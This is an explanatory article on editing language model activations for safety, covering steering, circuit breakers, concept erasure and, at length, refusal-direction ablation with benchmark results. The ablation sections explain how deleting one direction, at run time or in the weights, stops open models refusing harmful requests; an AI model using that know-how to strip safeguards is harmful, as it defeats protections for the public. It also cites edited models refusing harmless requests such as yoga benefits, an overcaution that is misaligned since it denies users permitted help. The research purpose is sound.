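# Steering language models away from harmful states or toward safe counterparts

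## What these interventions change inside a model

Most methods for preventing language models from producing harmful text either train the model on examples of better answers or use filters to block certain requests and replies. Other methods target the long lists of numbers a model computes to produce a reply. Some patterns in these numbers accompany harmful behaviour. Researchers can locate and change these patterns, either while the model runs or by altering its weights, the stored numbers that training produced.

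These methods differ in what they replace a harmful internal state with. Some move the state away from its original value by deleting part of it, rotating it until it no longer resembles that value, or moving it to a random point. Others move it toward a chosen safe state, such as the one produced by a harmless version of the same request. Any such edit can also damage the model's ordinary abilities, and the choice of replacement may affect how badly.

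### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. These vectors are ordered lists of numbers, several thousand long in a typical model. They then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the smaller open models. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state.

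In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current chat assistants, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the parts of a transformer as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream at layer ℓ is

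h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The attention part brings in information from the vectors of other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small feed-forward network, transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The residual stream is a running sum, so whatever one layer adds stays in it until a later layer cancels it, and a change at layer 12 reaches every layer above. An edit therefore has to specify which layers and which tokens it applies to.

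### Directions, and how researchers find them

Many concepts seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations. The usual way to find one is the difference in means. Researchers run the model on two sets of prompts, say harmful and harmless requests, record the activation at a fixed layer and token position, average within each set and subtract:

v = mean of h over harmful prompts − mean of h over harmless prompts.

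Dividing v by its length gives a unit vector, the direction. Averaging cancels out whatever varies within each set, such as topic, and leaves what differs between the sets, including accidental differences. If the harmful prompts happen to be shorter, the direction also reflects prompt length. Refusal is the most studied case, and Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that switches it on and off need not be the only place where the model represents it.

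Dot products and cosine similarity come up constantly in work on these interventions. For an activation with only two numbers, h = (3, 4), and a direction r = (1, 0), the dot product h·r = 3×1 + 4×0 = 3 measures how much of h lies along r. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths, so it compares only their directions. Since h has length 5 and r has length 1, their cosine is 3/5, or 0.6. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, −1 that they point in opposite directions, and 0 that they are orthogonal, or at right angles. Only one line is orthogonal to h in two dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions the vectors orthogonal to h fill a 4,095-dimensional space, and two vectors drawn at random will be nearly orthogonal anyway. Requiring a new state to be orthogonal to the old one therefore rules out very little.

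What a direction tracks depends on the token position where it is taken. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) follow earlier work in taking one direction at the last token of the user's instruction, which tracks whether the content is harmful, and another at the formatting tokens between the instruction and the reply, which tracks whether the model will refuse. They found the two directions close to orthogonal in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, so a state can indicate harmful content without indicating refusal.

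### Run-time edits, weight edits and training

At run time, extra code changes an activation as the model computes it, and the remaining layers continue from the changed value. The most common such edit, steering, adds a multiple of a fixed vector v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) note in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that the intended behaviour does not appear if steering is too weak, and that the model's performance collapses if it is too strong. Because these edits leave the weights unchanged, an operator can switch them off, and so can anyone else who has a copy of the model.

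Some edits can be built into the model's weights without changing their effect. Suppose a component writes Wx to the stream, where W is a matrix of weights and x is its input, and the edit removes the direction r from that output. Replacing W once with (I − rrᵀ)W gives the same result, because the identity matrix I leaves a vector unchanged and rrᵀ extracts the part along r. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *MidSteer* that the edit then adds no computation at run time. An edit that adds a vector is even simpler to build in, as a change to a layer's bias, the constant that the layer adds to every output.

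Fine-tuning with a loss on activations trains the model to produce the edited state, instead of computing that state with an explicit formula. The developer defines a loss that measures how far the activations on harmful text are from where they should be, and an optimiser adjusts the weights until the loss is small. Often the optimiser trains only small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen, a technique called LoRA. The loss usually includes a second term that keeps the model's activations or outputs close to the original ones on a retain set of ordinary examples.

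Trained and run-time edits can closely resemble each other. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) first replaced the activations on one prompt with those from another as the model ran, then trained the model to produce the substituted activations on its own. A run-time edit applies its formula exactly on every input, whereas a trained edit only approximates its target on the training examples, and its effect on other text depends on how well the training generalises.

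*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes both run-time steering and weight changes as adding a vector Δh to an activation. For a steering vector, Δh is the same for every input, while for a weight change ΔW, it is ΔW times the incoming activation, which varies with the input. Training can therefore produce a weight change that leaves harmless requests almost untouched. A constant steering vector shifts activations equally on harmless and harmful requests, unless a separate test is used to determine when to apply it.

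### Moving away

An edit moves away when its definition mentions only what the new state must not contain or resemble. The mildest version deletes a component. Directional ablation, for instance, subtracts from an activation its part along one direction:

h′ = h − (h·r)r.

In the toy example (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The second number, which stands for everything else the activation encodes, survives.

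A more drastic version makes the whole new state orthogonal to the whole old one. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breakers, which use this as their training target. Here (3, 4) could become (4, −3) or any multiple of it, such as (−8, 6). The requirement covers the whole state, so the numbers that encode grammar and topic count toward it as much as those that encode harm.

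Training can also drive harmful states to a random vector. This is a borderline case because the vector is a specific target. It belongs with the edits that steer away from harmful states because the vector is used only for being unrelated to the old state, and any other random vector would have worked as well.

The edits differ widely in how much they constrain the model's new state. Deletion determines it exactly from the old state, whereas the orthogonal target lets training settle on almost any state. None of the edits, as defined, requires the new state to be one the model ever occupies in ordinary use.

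### Moving toward a safe counterpart

An edit moves toward a counterpart when it is defined as making the new state match a specified safe state or set of safe states. "Safe" has three meanings in this literature, and they lead to different behaviour.

The safe counterpart can be the model's state on a matched benign request. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, use this approach against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on a bad behaviour. They pair a question that contains a trigger with an ordinary question, and train the model so that its internal representation of the first resembles that of the second. The aim is for the model to give an ordinary answer even when the trigger is present.

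For jailbreaks, which disguise a request so that a model fulfils it instead of refusing, the same authors instead use a harmful request that the model already refuses as the partner. Irpan and colleagues likewise pair a disguised request with its undisguised version. Both methods steer the model toward the state it is in when it refuses. Chua and colleagues also steer toward refusal, but they use a direction instead of a partner prompt. They describe a plain harmful request as activating both the harmfulness and refusal directions, and a benign request as activating neither. Matching a jailbreak to a refused request therefore keeps the harmfulness direction active and leads the model to refuse, whereas matching it to a benign request removes that activation and leads the model to help. The benign match makes sense only when there is an innocent request to answer.

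The third meaning is the distribution of benign states, so a harmful state has no individual partner. *Representation Surgery* (2024) shifts one class of activations so that its mean equals that of another class, then extends the method to the covariance, which measures how the activation values vary together. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) takes a looser approach, training a classifier to separate the hidden states of safe responses from those of unsafe ones. During generation, it makes the smallest correction that steers a state toward the region classed as safe. That region can include points the model never produces, so a state may pass the classifier and still be unlike any real benign state.

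### Why the destination might matter

During training, a model's later layers receive only states produced by its earlier layers, so their weights are fitted to those states. If an edit creates a different kind of state, training has not constrained how the later layers process it, and the output may be garbled or wrong in ways unrelated to the harm. An edit toward a safe counterpart is meant to produce a state the later layers already handle. By this reasoning, it should reduce the model's competence less than an edit that only steers away from a harmful state.

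Xu and colleagues state the core of the argument as two assumptions. The first is that activations on inputs the model handles well lie on or near a low-dimensional set, called the manifold. The second is that the further an edit pushes an activation from the manifold, the less reliably the rest of the network decodes it. The idea has earlier roots in experiments that disable part of a network to see what that part does. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) lists four possible replacements for the missing activation: zero, noise, the average activation, or an activation from another input. It describes zero as typically out of distribution, while an activation from another input occurs naturally. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors averages and activations from other inputs for the same reason. Using zero or noise corresponds to steering away from a harmful state,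 while using either of the other two replacements corresponds to steering toward a safe one.

Older evidence points the other way. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) started from the expectation that fixing a unit at an unlikely value would badly hurt a network, but found that in image classifiers, setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. Perhaps zero was the more usual value, since many units in such networks are off much of the time. If so, an average is not always a typical state.

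In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that, under mild conditions, a steered activation almost surely equals no activation that any prompt could produce, even when the steering vector is a difference in means. They treat the squared distance between a steered activation and a natural one as a function of the model's weights, and show that this function is real-analytic (it equals its Taylor series around every point) and nonzero for at least some weights. Such a function can be zero only on a set of weights that has probability zero. The result is intuitive because there are only countably many prompts, so the states they produce leave almost all of a continuous space unreachable. But some unreachable points are very close to a natural state. The theorem rules out only exact matches, while competence presumably depends on distance. It applies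 equally to steering toward a safe state and steering away from a harmful one.

Not every divergence in a model's representations has consequences. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless divergence from harmful divergence, which activates hidden pathways and dormant behaviours. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that divergence is harmless when it lies in directions that later computation ignores. Neither paper offers a general test for telling the two apart in advance.

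*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge to the hypothesis. The researchers inserted artificial activations into the middle of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models and found that these came to behave more like natural ones over successive layers. They interpret this as error correction, in which the layers return stray states to regions that yield coherent text. If that is right, later layers can repair much of what an edit disturbs, and a missing destination matters less than the hypothesis implies. The same process could also return a weakly edited state to the harmful behaviour.

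So the off-distribution argument is a hypothesis, and refusal ablation, circuit breakers, unlearning and the other interventions test it. If it is right, then of two edits that suppress a harmful behaviour equally well, the one that moves activations to a safe counterpart will reduce competence less. A fair comparison has to use moves of the same size, since any strong enough push does damage. It also has to account for how often each edit affects harmless input, which may matter more than the destination. If an edit changes activations only on harmful text, moving them to an unusable state garbles the replies to harmful requests and leaves other replies intact. The destination affects ordinary competence only when the edit also changes activations on harmless requests, most likely those close to the harmful subject.

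### The main tests

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, usually under a jailbreak, that the model fulfils. *J-Anchor* (2026), which presents a defence that restores refusal, uses a classifier from the HarmBench test suite to identify the replies that count. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, which *J-Anchor* measures on 550 safe prompts from sets designed to provoke needless caution. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional, scored by the percentage correct. MT-Bench consists of short open-ended conversations that another language model grades out of ten. Both can miss damage in areas they do not sample. Fluency is whether the output is readable text. Xu and colleagues give "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##" as an example of a restaurant review that is not.

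## Refusal ablation and what deleting a direction costs

Deleting one direction is the smallest edit that moves a state away from where it was, and researchers have studied it most closely for refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each a direction that controls whether the model refuses. Deleting it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

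Refusal ablation is useful here as evidence about deleting a direction, because it changes one behaviour drastically and lets researchers check what else changes. It makes a model less safe, so it is not a defence.

### One direction for refusal

Arditi and colleagues computed differences in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, using the formatting tokens between the instruction and the reply. Each layer and token position gave a candidate direction, and they kept the one that affected refusal most among those that passed a set of checks. In one check, which matters for all their later results on competence, they compared the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts with and without the direction. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and rejected any direction that scored 0.1 or more.

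They then posed 100 harmful requests and scored the replies by searching for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and by using a classifier, Llama Guard 2, to check for unsafe content. The two scores can differ because a reply may contain neither a refusal nor anything harmful. In Llama-3 8B, deletion cut the share of refusals from 95% to 1% and the share of replies classed as safe from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction had the opposite effect. Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

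The claim that refusal depends on a single direction needs some qualification. With that direction deleted, Llama-2 7B fulfilled 79.9% of the harmful requests in HarmBench when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default prompt, which instructs it to be safe. Qwen 7B, edited the same way, fulfilled over 70% with or without a system prompt, even when the researchers used Llama-2's. Some models evidently have another way to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found that their directions differ geometrically but share a large common component. Deleting a single direction built from prompts of all 11 kinds suppressed refusal broadly across categories and models.

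It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect on refusal, and acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, do not refuse. Yet the paper found that their activations already align with the chat model's refusal direction on harmful prompts and not on harmless ones, so safety training may have attached refusal to a distinction already present in the model. Later work separates harmfulness from refusal more carefully.

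Whatever the refusal direction represents, it does not contain the knowledge or skill needed to produce harmful text. The edited models complied with harmful requests because deleting the direction removed refusal without removing that knowledge or skill. Deleting part of a model can make it safer only if the harmful behaviour depends on that part.

### The projection, and why a weight edit matches it

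Write x for an activation and r̂ for the unit vector along the refusal direction. Directional ablation replaces x with

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx.

Here r̂ᵀx is the dot product of r̂ and x. Arditi and colleagues applied this deletion at every layer and every token, because later layers could add the direction back if it were deleted at only one layer.

Removing r̂ from everything the weights write to the stream has exactly the same effect. If a component with weight matrix W adds Wt to the stream for an input t, deleting r̂ afterwards gives

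x′ = (x − r̂r̂ᵀx) + (W − r̂r̂ᵀW)t.

If the stream already has nothing along r̂, the first bracket is x, and only W needs to change. The stream starts as the token's embedding and later components add to it, so it has nothing along r̂ if neither the embedding nor any of those components writes along r̂. For example, let r̂ be (1, 0) and let two components write (3, 4) and (1, 2). Their sum is (4, 6), which deletion turns into (0, 6). Setting the first number in each contribution to zero beforehand gives the same result, (0, 4) + (0, 2) = (0, 6).

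Because altering the weights is equivalent to deleting the direction at run time, benchmark scores for the altered weights apply to both. The edit removes the component along r̂ from every state, whether the request is harmful or harmless, so a harmless state moves by the length of its component.

### What the 2024 models lost

Arditi and colleagues ran the original and edited versions of all 13 models on standard tests. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so the figures are of historical interest. The table shows percent accuracy for four of the models before and after deletion. GSM8K contains school-level arithmetic word problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

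| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 65.8 → 65.0 | 75.9 → 74.3 | 51.7 → 48.3 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |

Excluding TruthfulQA, the average loss was under 1%, and in most cases the researchers could not distinguish the change from noise. Yi 34B and Qwen 7B were the exceptions. Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, or 13% of its original score.

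TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Its questions touch on conspiracies and stereotypes, and a good answer often starts by rejecting the premise. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B replied that there was no evidence for this, while the edited version gave reasons a government might hide the truth. However, the edited Llama-3 70B still corrected a user who wanted proof that the Earth is flat. The damage was clearest on questions where the model should object but not refuse, a behaviour close to the one deleted.

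These results come from directions that had already passed the check on harmless prompts. They show that each of the 13 models has a direction that can be deleted with little damage to the model, but they are weaker evidence of how much damage deleting a direction found another way would do.

The same paper compared deletion with subtracting the whole difference-in-means vector at one layer. Both cut Llama-3 8B's refusals to 1%. The researchers also measured average cross-entropy per token on replies that the unedited model had written to harmless instructions. Cross-entropy is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the text. It rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under deletion and to 0.441 under subtraction, and subtraction did worse than deletion in all 13 models.

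Their explanation is geometric. Subtraction moves harmful states to roughly where harmless states lie along the direction, but it moves harmless states just as far, out of their usual range. Deletion barely moves a harmless state whose component along the direction was already near zero. So an edit can move harmful states to a reasonable place and still do damage by displacing harmless ones.

### When zero is the wrong value

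Deleting a direction therefore does little damage only if ordinary states have a component near zero along it, and nothing guarantees that they do. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that the zero vector has no special status as a default. Typical activations are often far from it, and a network's usual level of a behaviour is seldom "none". On their account, the amount of refusal in a state is an affine function of the activation (a linear function plus a constant), so the point at which there is no refusal has to be measured.

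Their alternative, affine concept editing, deletes the component and puts a reference value in its place:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx + r̂r̂ᵀμ.

Here μ is the mean activation on prompts that the model answers. Suppose harmless states average 10 along r̂ and harmful ones average 13. The difference of 3 then encodes the decision to refuse, but deletion sets the component along r̂ to 0 for both groups, which moves the harmless states by 10 on average. The affine edit sets it to 10 for both groups, a value at which the model normally works.

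A further term, αr, makes the edit adjustable, where r is the mean refused state minus the mean answered state. Setting α to 0 gives every state the average component along r of answered prompts, and setting it to 1 gives every state that of refused prompts. At 1, Llama 3 8B also refused to give advice about changing careers. The edit moves each state to a mean of real states along this one direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

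Marshall and colleagues tried this on ten models. The striking case was Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that carries forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention over earlier tokens. Plain deletion made it answer a harmful request with digits, punctuation and fragments of words. With the reference mean, it wrote fluent prose. The prose complied with the request because the reference was the state of an answered prompt.

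This evidence is limited because the paper prints only one reply from each edit and doesn't test general ability. Still, when the researchers inspected the activations, they found that deletion was a much stronger intervention in this network than in Llama 2, as their account predicts. Their account also fits the earlier results of Arditi and colleagues, who plotted the states of Gemma 7B and found that deletion brought harmful states close to harmless ones without moving the harmless ones far, so zero happened to be a usable value in that model.

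The affine edit did not give complete control either. Llama 3 8B refused harmful and harmless prompts at nearly the same rate only when α was about −0.5 or 1.5, outside the range that the theory prescribes. The direction may have been slightly wrong, or some of the information about refusal may lie elsewhere in the activation. Preliminary trials with LEACE, a more thorough erasure method, did not improve the results and often made them worse.

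### Two later measurements

Results for newer models conflict on how much deleting the refusal direction harms performance. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, studied whether a model can recognise that an attacker wrote the opening of one of its replies. They deleted the refusal direction to see whether recognition depends on it, then used 1,000 MMLU questions to check that the models still worked. Across six models, accuracy changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, with the largest change in Qwen3-32B, from 74.7% to 72.6%. Deleting random directions also changed accuracy by no more than 2.1 points. With 1,000 questions, a score near 74% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so even the largest change may be mostly due to chance.

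In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026) tested the original and edited versions of four models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. The three tests were AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and BBEH Mini, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The edited model scored lower in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5 to 30% of its original score.

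| | Nguyen and colleagues | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen3-8B, 14B and 32B; Gemma-3-12B and 27B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen-7B; Qwen3-8B; GPT-OSS-20B |
| Answer format | One letter, with Qwen's reasoning switched off | Long reasoning, then an answer |
| Prompts compared to find the direction | Harmful and harmless | Refused and answered, all harmful or borderline |
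| Tokens used | End of the prompt | The whole chain of thought |
| Limit on change to harmless replies | KL below 0.1 where possible | None |
| Random-direction control | Yes | No |
| Change after deletion | At most 2.1 points | Mostly losses of 5 to 30%, relative |

Part of the contrast comes from the units. If a model scores 40% on a test, a 10% relative loss is 4 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score on one run by more than 3 points. Neither the units nor the small number of problems explains why ten of twelve comparisons went the same way.

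### Task, model or direction

Both studies edited Qwen3-8B, starting from the same weights, which limits how much of the difference in results the choice of model can explain. The model's MMLU score hardly changed, but at least one of its three reasoning scores must have fallen, since only two of the twelve comparisons showed no loss. The studies differed in whether the model reasoned at length, which tests they used and which direction the researchers deleted.

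Reasoning changes how a model refuses. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that refusal in a distilled reasoning model depends on the written chain of thought as well as on activations. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablation removed refusals less reliably in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models, and they suspect that refusal and general ability are partly entangled in reasoning models. That is plausible, because a model that deliberates about whether to help may use some of the same machinery to work through a proof. However, their experiment cannot confirm it without a comparison showing how much ability the model loses when a random direction is ablated.

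There is better evidence that the MMLU result reflects the test. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in two forms. When the model had to answer freely, its states on questions it usually refused had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. When it had to give a single letter, the cosine fell to about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts, and the model almost always answered. Deleting the direction hardly changed which letter it chose. The evidence from Qwen3-8B was weak. A model taking a letter-only test thus makes little use of the refusal direction even when the subject is dangerous, and MMLU's subjects are mostly harmless.

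Nguyen and colleagues' data also suggest that MMLU can miss the damage done by deleting a direction. Their models usually claimed their own replies as intended more often than replies an attacker had begun, and the researchers used the difference to measure recognition. In Qwen3-14B, deleting random directions took this difference from 41.8 points to −3.1 on average, yet MMLU stayed within its narrow band. The evidence from Gemma-3-12B is stronger. No direction in that model met the limit on KL divergence, so the researchers used one that scored 1.8, about 18 times the limit. They concluded that deleting it removed a good deal of benign behaviour, but the model's MMLU score barely changed.

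Damage from ablation may be easier to see in long answers than in short ones. Suppose an edit gives each token a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unrecoverable error. An answer of 200 tokens would then fail about 2% of the time, and a chain of 10,000 tokens about 63% of the time. Real models correct some of their errors, so this overstates the effect, but it shows how an edit could look harmless on MMLU and still lower scores on AIME. GPQA Diamond is multiple choice like MMLU, so the relevant difference would be the reasoning before the answer, not the answer's format. After ablation, Yamaguchi and colleagues saw more chains of thought that never finished, and some that looped or turned into gibberish, especially in GPT-OSS-20B. On harmful prompts, the share of unfinished chains for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.5% to 2.7%.

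Length cannot be the whole explanation. GSM8K also requires worked solutions, though much shorter ones, and 12 of the 13 models from 2024 lost no more than 1.6 points on it. The direction deleted from those models had passed the check on harmless prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues used a looser requirement, choosing the layer by how well deletion suppressed refusal and how many replies remained complete and coherent. Averaging over whole chains of thought also mixes other differences between refusing and complying into the direction, such as the style or length of the reasoning. In their models, the resulting direction generally had a low cosine similarity with one taken from the end of the prompt, so the two studies probably deleted quite different directions even in Qwen3-8B.

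MMLU was probably too insensitive to detect much damage, and the reasoning models probably lost more accuracy than necessary because researchers had not screened their directions for side effects. An experiment could test this by separately deleting three directions from one model, such as Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on: a screened direction from the end of the prompt, the direction from the chain of thought, and a random one. If deleting the screened direction lowered AIME scores no more than deleting the random one, the losses would come from how researchers chose the direction. If it lowered them much more, refusal and reasoning would share something that deletion cannot separate.

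## Concept erasure and its guarantee

Concept erasure succeeds if a new classifier trained on the edited activations cannot tell whether the concept was present. This test does not depend on the model's behaviour, whereas researchers judge refusal ablation by whether the model stops refusing. Concept erasure comes partly from fairness research, where a developer may want to keep a classifier from using gender or race, and partly from interpretability, where removing a concept can show whether a model relied on it.

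### Linear guardedness

Let x be an activation and Z a label, such as 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. A linear predictor multiplies each number in x by a weight and adds the results to a constant. The activations linearly guard Z if no linear predictor does better than a constant guess. If 30% of requests are harmful, no linear predictor does better than giving every request a 30% chance of being harmful. This must hold for every loss that is convex in the prediction, including cross-entropy and squared error.

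Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that activations linearly guard a label exactly when their mean is the same in every class. If the means are equal, a linear predictor's average output is also the same in every class. With a convex loss, replacing the varying outputs by their average cannot make the loss worse, so a constant does at least as well. If the means differ, a predictor can gain a little by leaning toward the difference. With two classes, and a share p of the data having Z = 1,

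Cov(x, Z) = p(1 − p)v,

where v is the difference in means. Guardedness, equal class means and zero covariance are therefore the same condition, and a linear eraser only has to bring v to zero.

### The smallest edit that erases a concept

Many edits meet this condition, including the useless one that sends every activation to the same point. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) considers affine maps, which multiply x by a matrix P and add a constant vector b, and takes the one that changes activations least on average:

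minimise E‖Px + b − x‖² subject to Cov(Px + b, Z) = 0.

The solution has a closed form:

r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean activation, W is a whitening matrix, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and Π is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which whitened activations covary with the label. Raw activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and many of their coordinates are correlated. Whitening transforms them so that the variance is 1 in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. In the whitened space, LEACE finds the part of the activation that carries the concept, then converts that part back to the original space and subtracts it from the activation.

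For a concept with two classes, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − v · [vᵀΣ⁺(x − μ)] / [vᵀΣ⁺v],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and Σ⁺ its (pseudo-)inverse. LEACE thus moves each activation along the difference in means, as ablation does, but uses the other coordinates to decide how far. Suppose an activation has two numbers with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and only the first differs on average between the classes. Ablation sets the first number to 0. LEACE sets it to 0.8 times the second, which is the value the second number predicts. Both edits equalise the class means, but the average squared change is 1 for ablation and 0.36 for LEACE.

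LEACE keeps the overall mean μ because moving it would not help erase the concept. Adding a constant to every activation leaves the covariance with the label unchanged, but adds the constant's squared length to the average squared change. The two class means therefore meet at μ, whose position depends on the proportion of harmful requests in the data. If half of the examples are harmful requests, LEACE moves harmless states on average halfway toward the harmful ones; if 1% are, harmless states hardly move. The affine edit of Marshall and colleagues instead uses the mean of answered prompts, which does not depend on that proportion.

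### Directional ablation as a special case

Gaintseva and colleagues proved that directional ablation is the same as LEACE when activations have zero mean and an identity covariance matrix. Under these conditions, the constant b is zero and whitening leaves the activations unchanged, so LEACE reduces to the projection that removes v.

Real activations satisfy neither assumption. Ablation along v still equalises the class means, so linear guardedness still holds, at least at the layer where v was measured. But ablation is no longer the smallest edit that achieves this. If typical states lie far from zero along v, ablation moves all of them far from where they were, as in Marshall and colleagues' recurrent network. If v is correlated with other features, ablation also removes whatever those features contribute along v.

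Gaintseva and colleagues compared the two edits by trying to stop chat models from writing about horses. They edited the output of every attention layer, and another language model scored how much of a given subject the texts contained, from 0 to 10. The edit's strength multiplies the part that is subtracted, so a strength of 1 is exact erasure. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B, with the last two columns averaged over prompts about motorcycles, cows, pigs, dogs and legislators.

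| Strength | Horses, ablation | Horses, LEACE | Other subjects, ablation | Other subjects, LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 8.2 |

At strength 3, LEACE nearly eliminated horses and left the other subjects intact, while ablation roughly halved all subjects. LEACE was less selective in Llama-2 7B, where the same strength cut horses to 0.2 and the other subjects from 8.5 to about 4.

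The guarantee applies only at strength 1, but the model still wrote about horses at that strength. One likely reason is that the edit covered only attention outputs, so the token embeddings and the MLPs could still write the concept to the residual stream. At strength 3, the edit suppressed the horses by pushing the activations past the neutral point rather than by erasing the concept. The covariance with the label is −2 times its original value, so a linear classifier could still find the concept easily, with its sign reversed.

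### Erasing a concept at every layer

Belrose and colleagues instead edited the input to every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the edits in order from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. They applied the procedure to LLaMA and Pythia, both from 2023, to target the concept of part of speech (such as noun or verb).

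They measured the damage in bits per byte, a logarithmic form of perplexity that gives the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text. Lower scores are better. As a control, they deleted as many random directions as the concept occupied. They also tried SAL, an earlier method that removes the covariance with the label but doesn't adjust for correlations between features or restore the mean. The last column gives the score of a baseline that predicts tokens from their frequency alone.

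| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The researchers concluded that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. SAL did more damage than LEACE in all seven models they tested, although both remove the same linear information. The difference must come from what else SAL disturbs, which is good evidence that the size of an edit matters as well as its target.

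Some of the damage under LEACE may also be a side effect of the edit rather than a result of losing grammatical information. Three of the four Pythia models ended up worse than the token-frequency baseline. A model that had lost only grammatical information could in principle still predict from token frequencies, so a worse score suggests that the later layers were receiving states they could not use. The random control does not rule this out, because it matches the number of deleted directions but not how far the activations move, and activations probably vary much more along part-of-speech directions than along random ones.

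LEACE deletes very little. It removes 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech. INLP, an older method, repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the directions it uses. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions from the language model BERT, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance.

### Recovering an erased concept

The guarantee covers only linear predictors. Suppose harmless states cluster around 0 along some direction and harmful ones split evenly between −1 and 1. The class means are equal, so the states linearly guard the label, but squaring the position along that direction separates the two classes. A language model's later layers are nonlinear, so they might still recover the label. Belrose and colleagues argue that networks mostly store features linearly, so linear erasure may be enough in practice. They also warn that a model trained under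 such a constraint might learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

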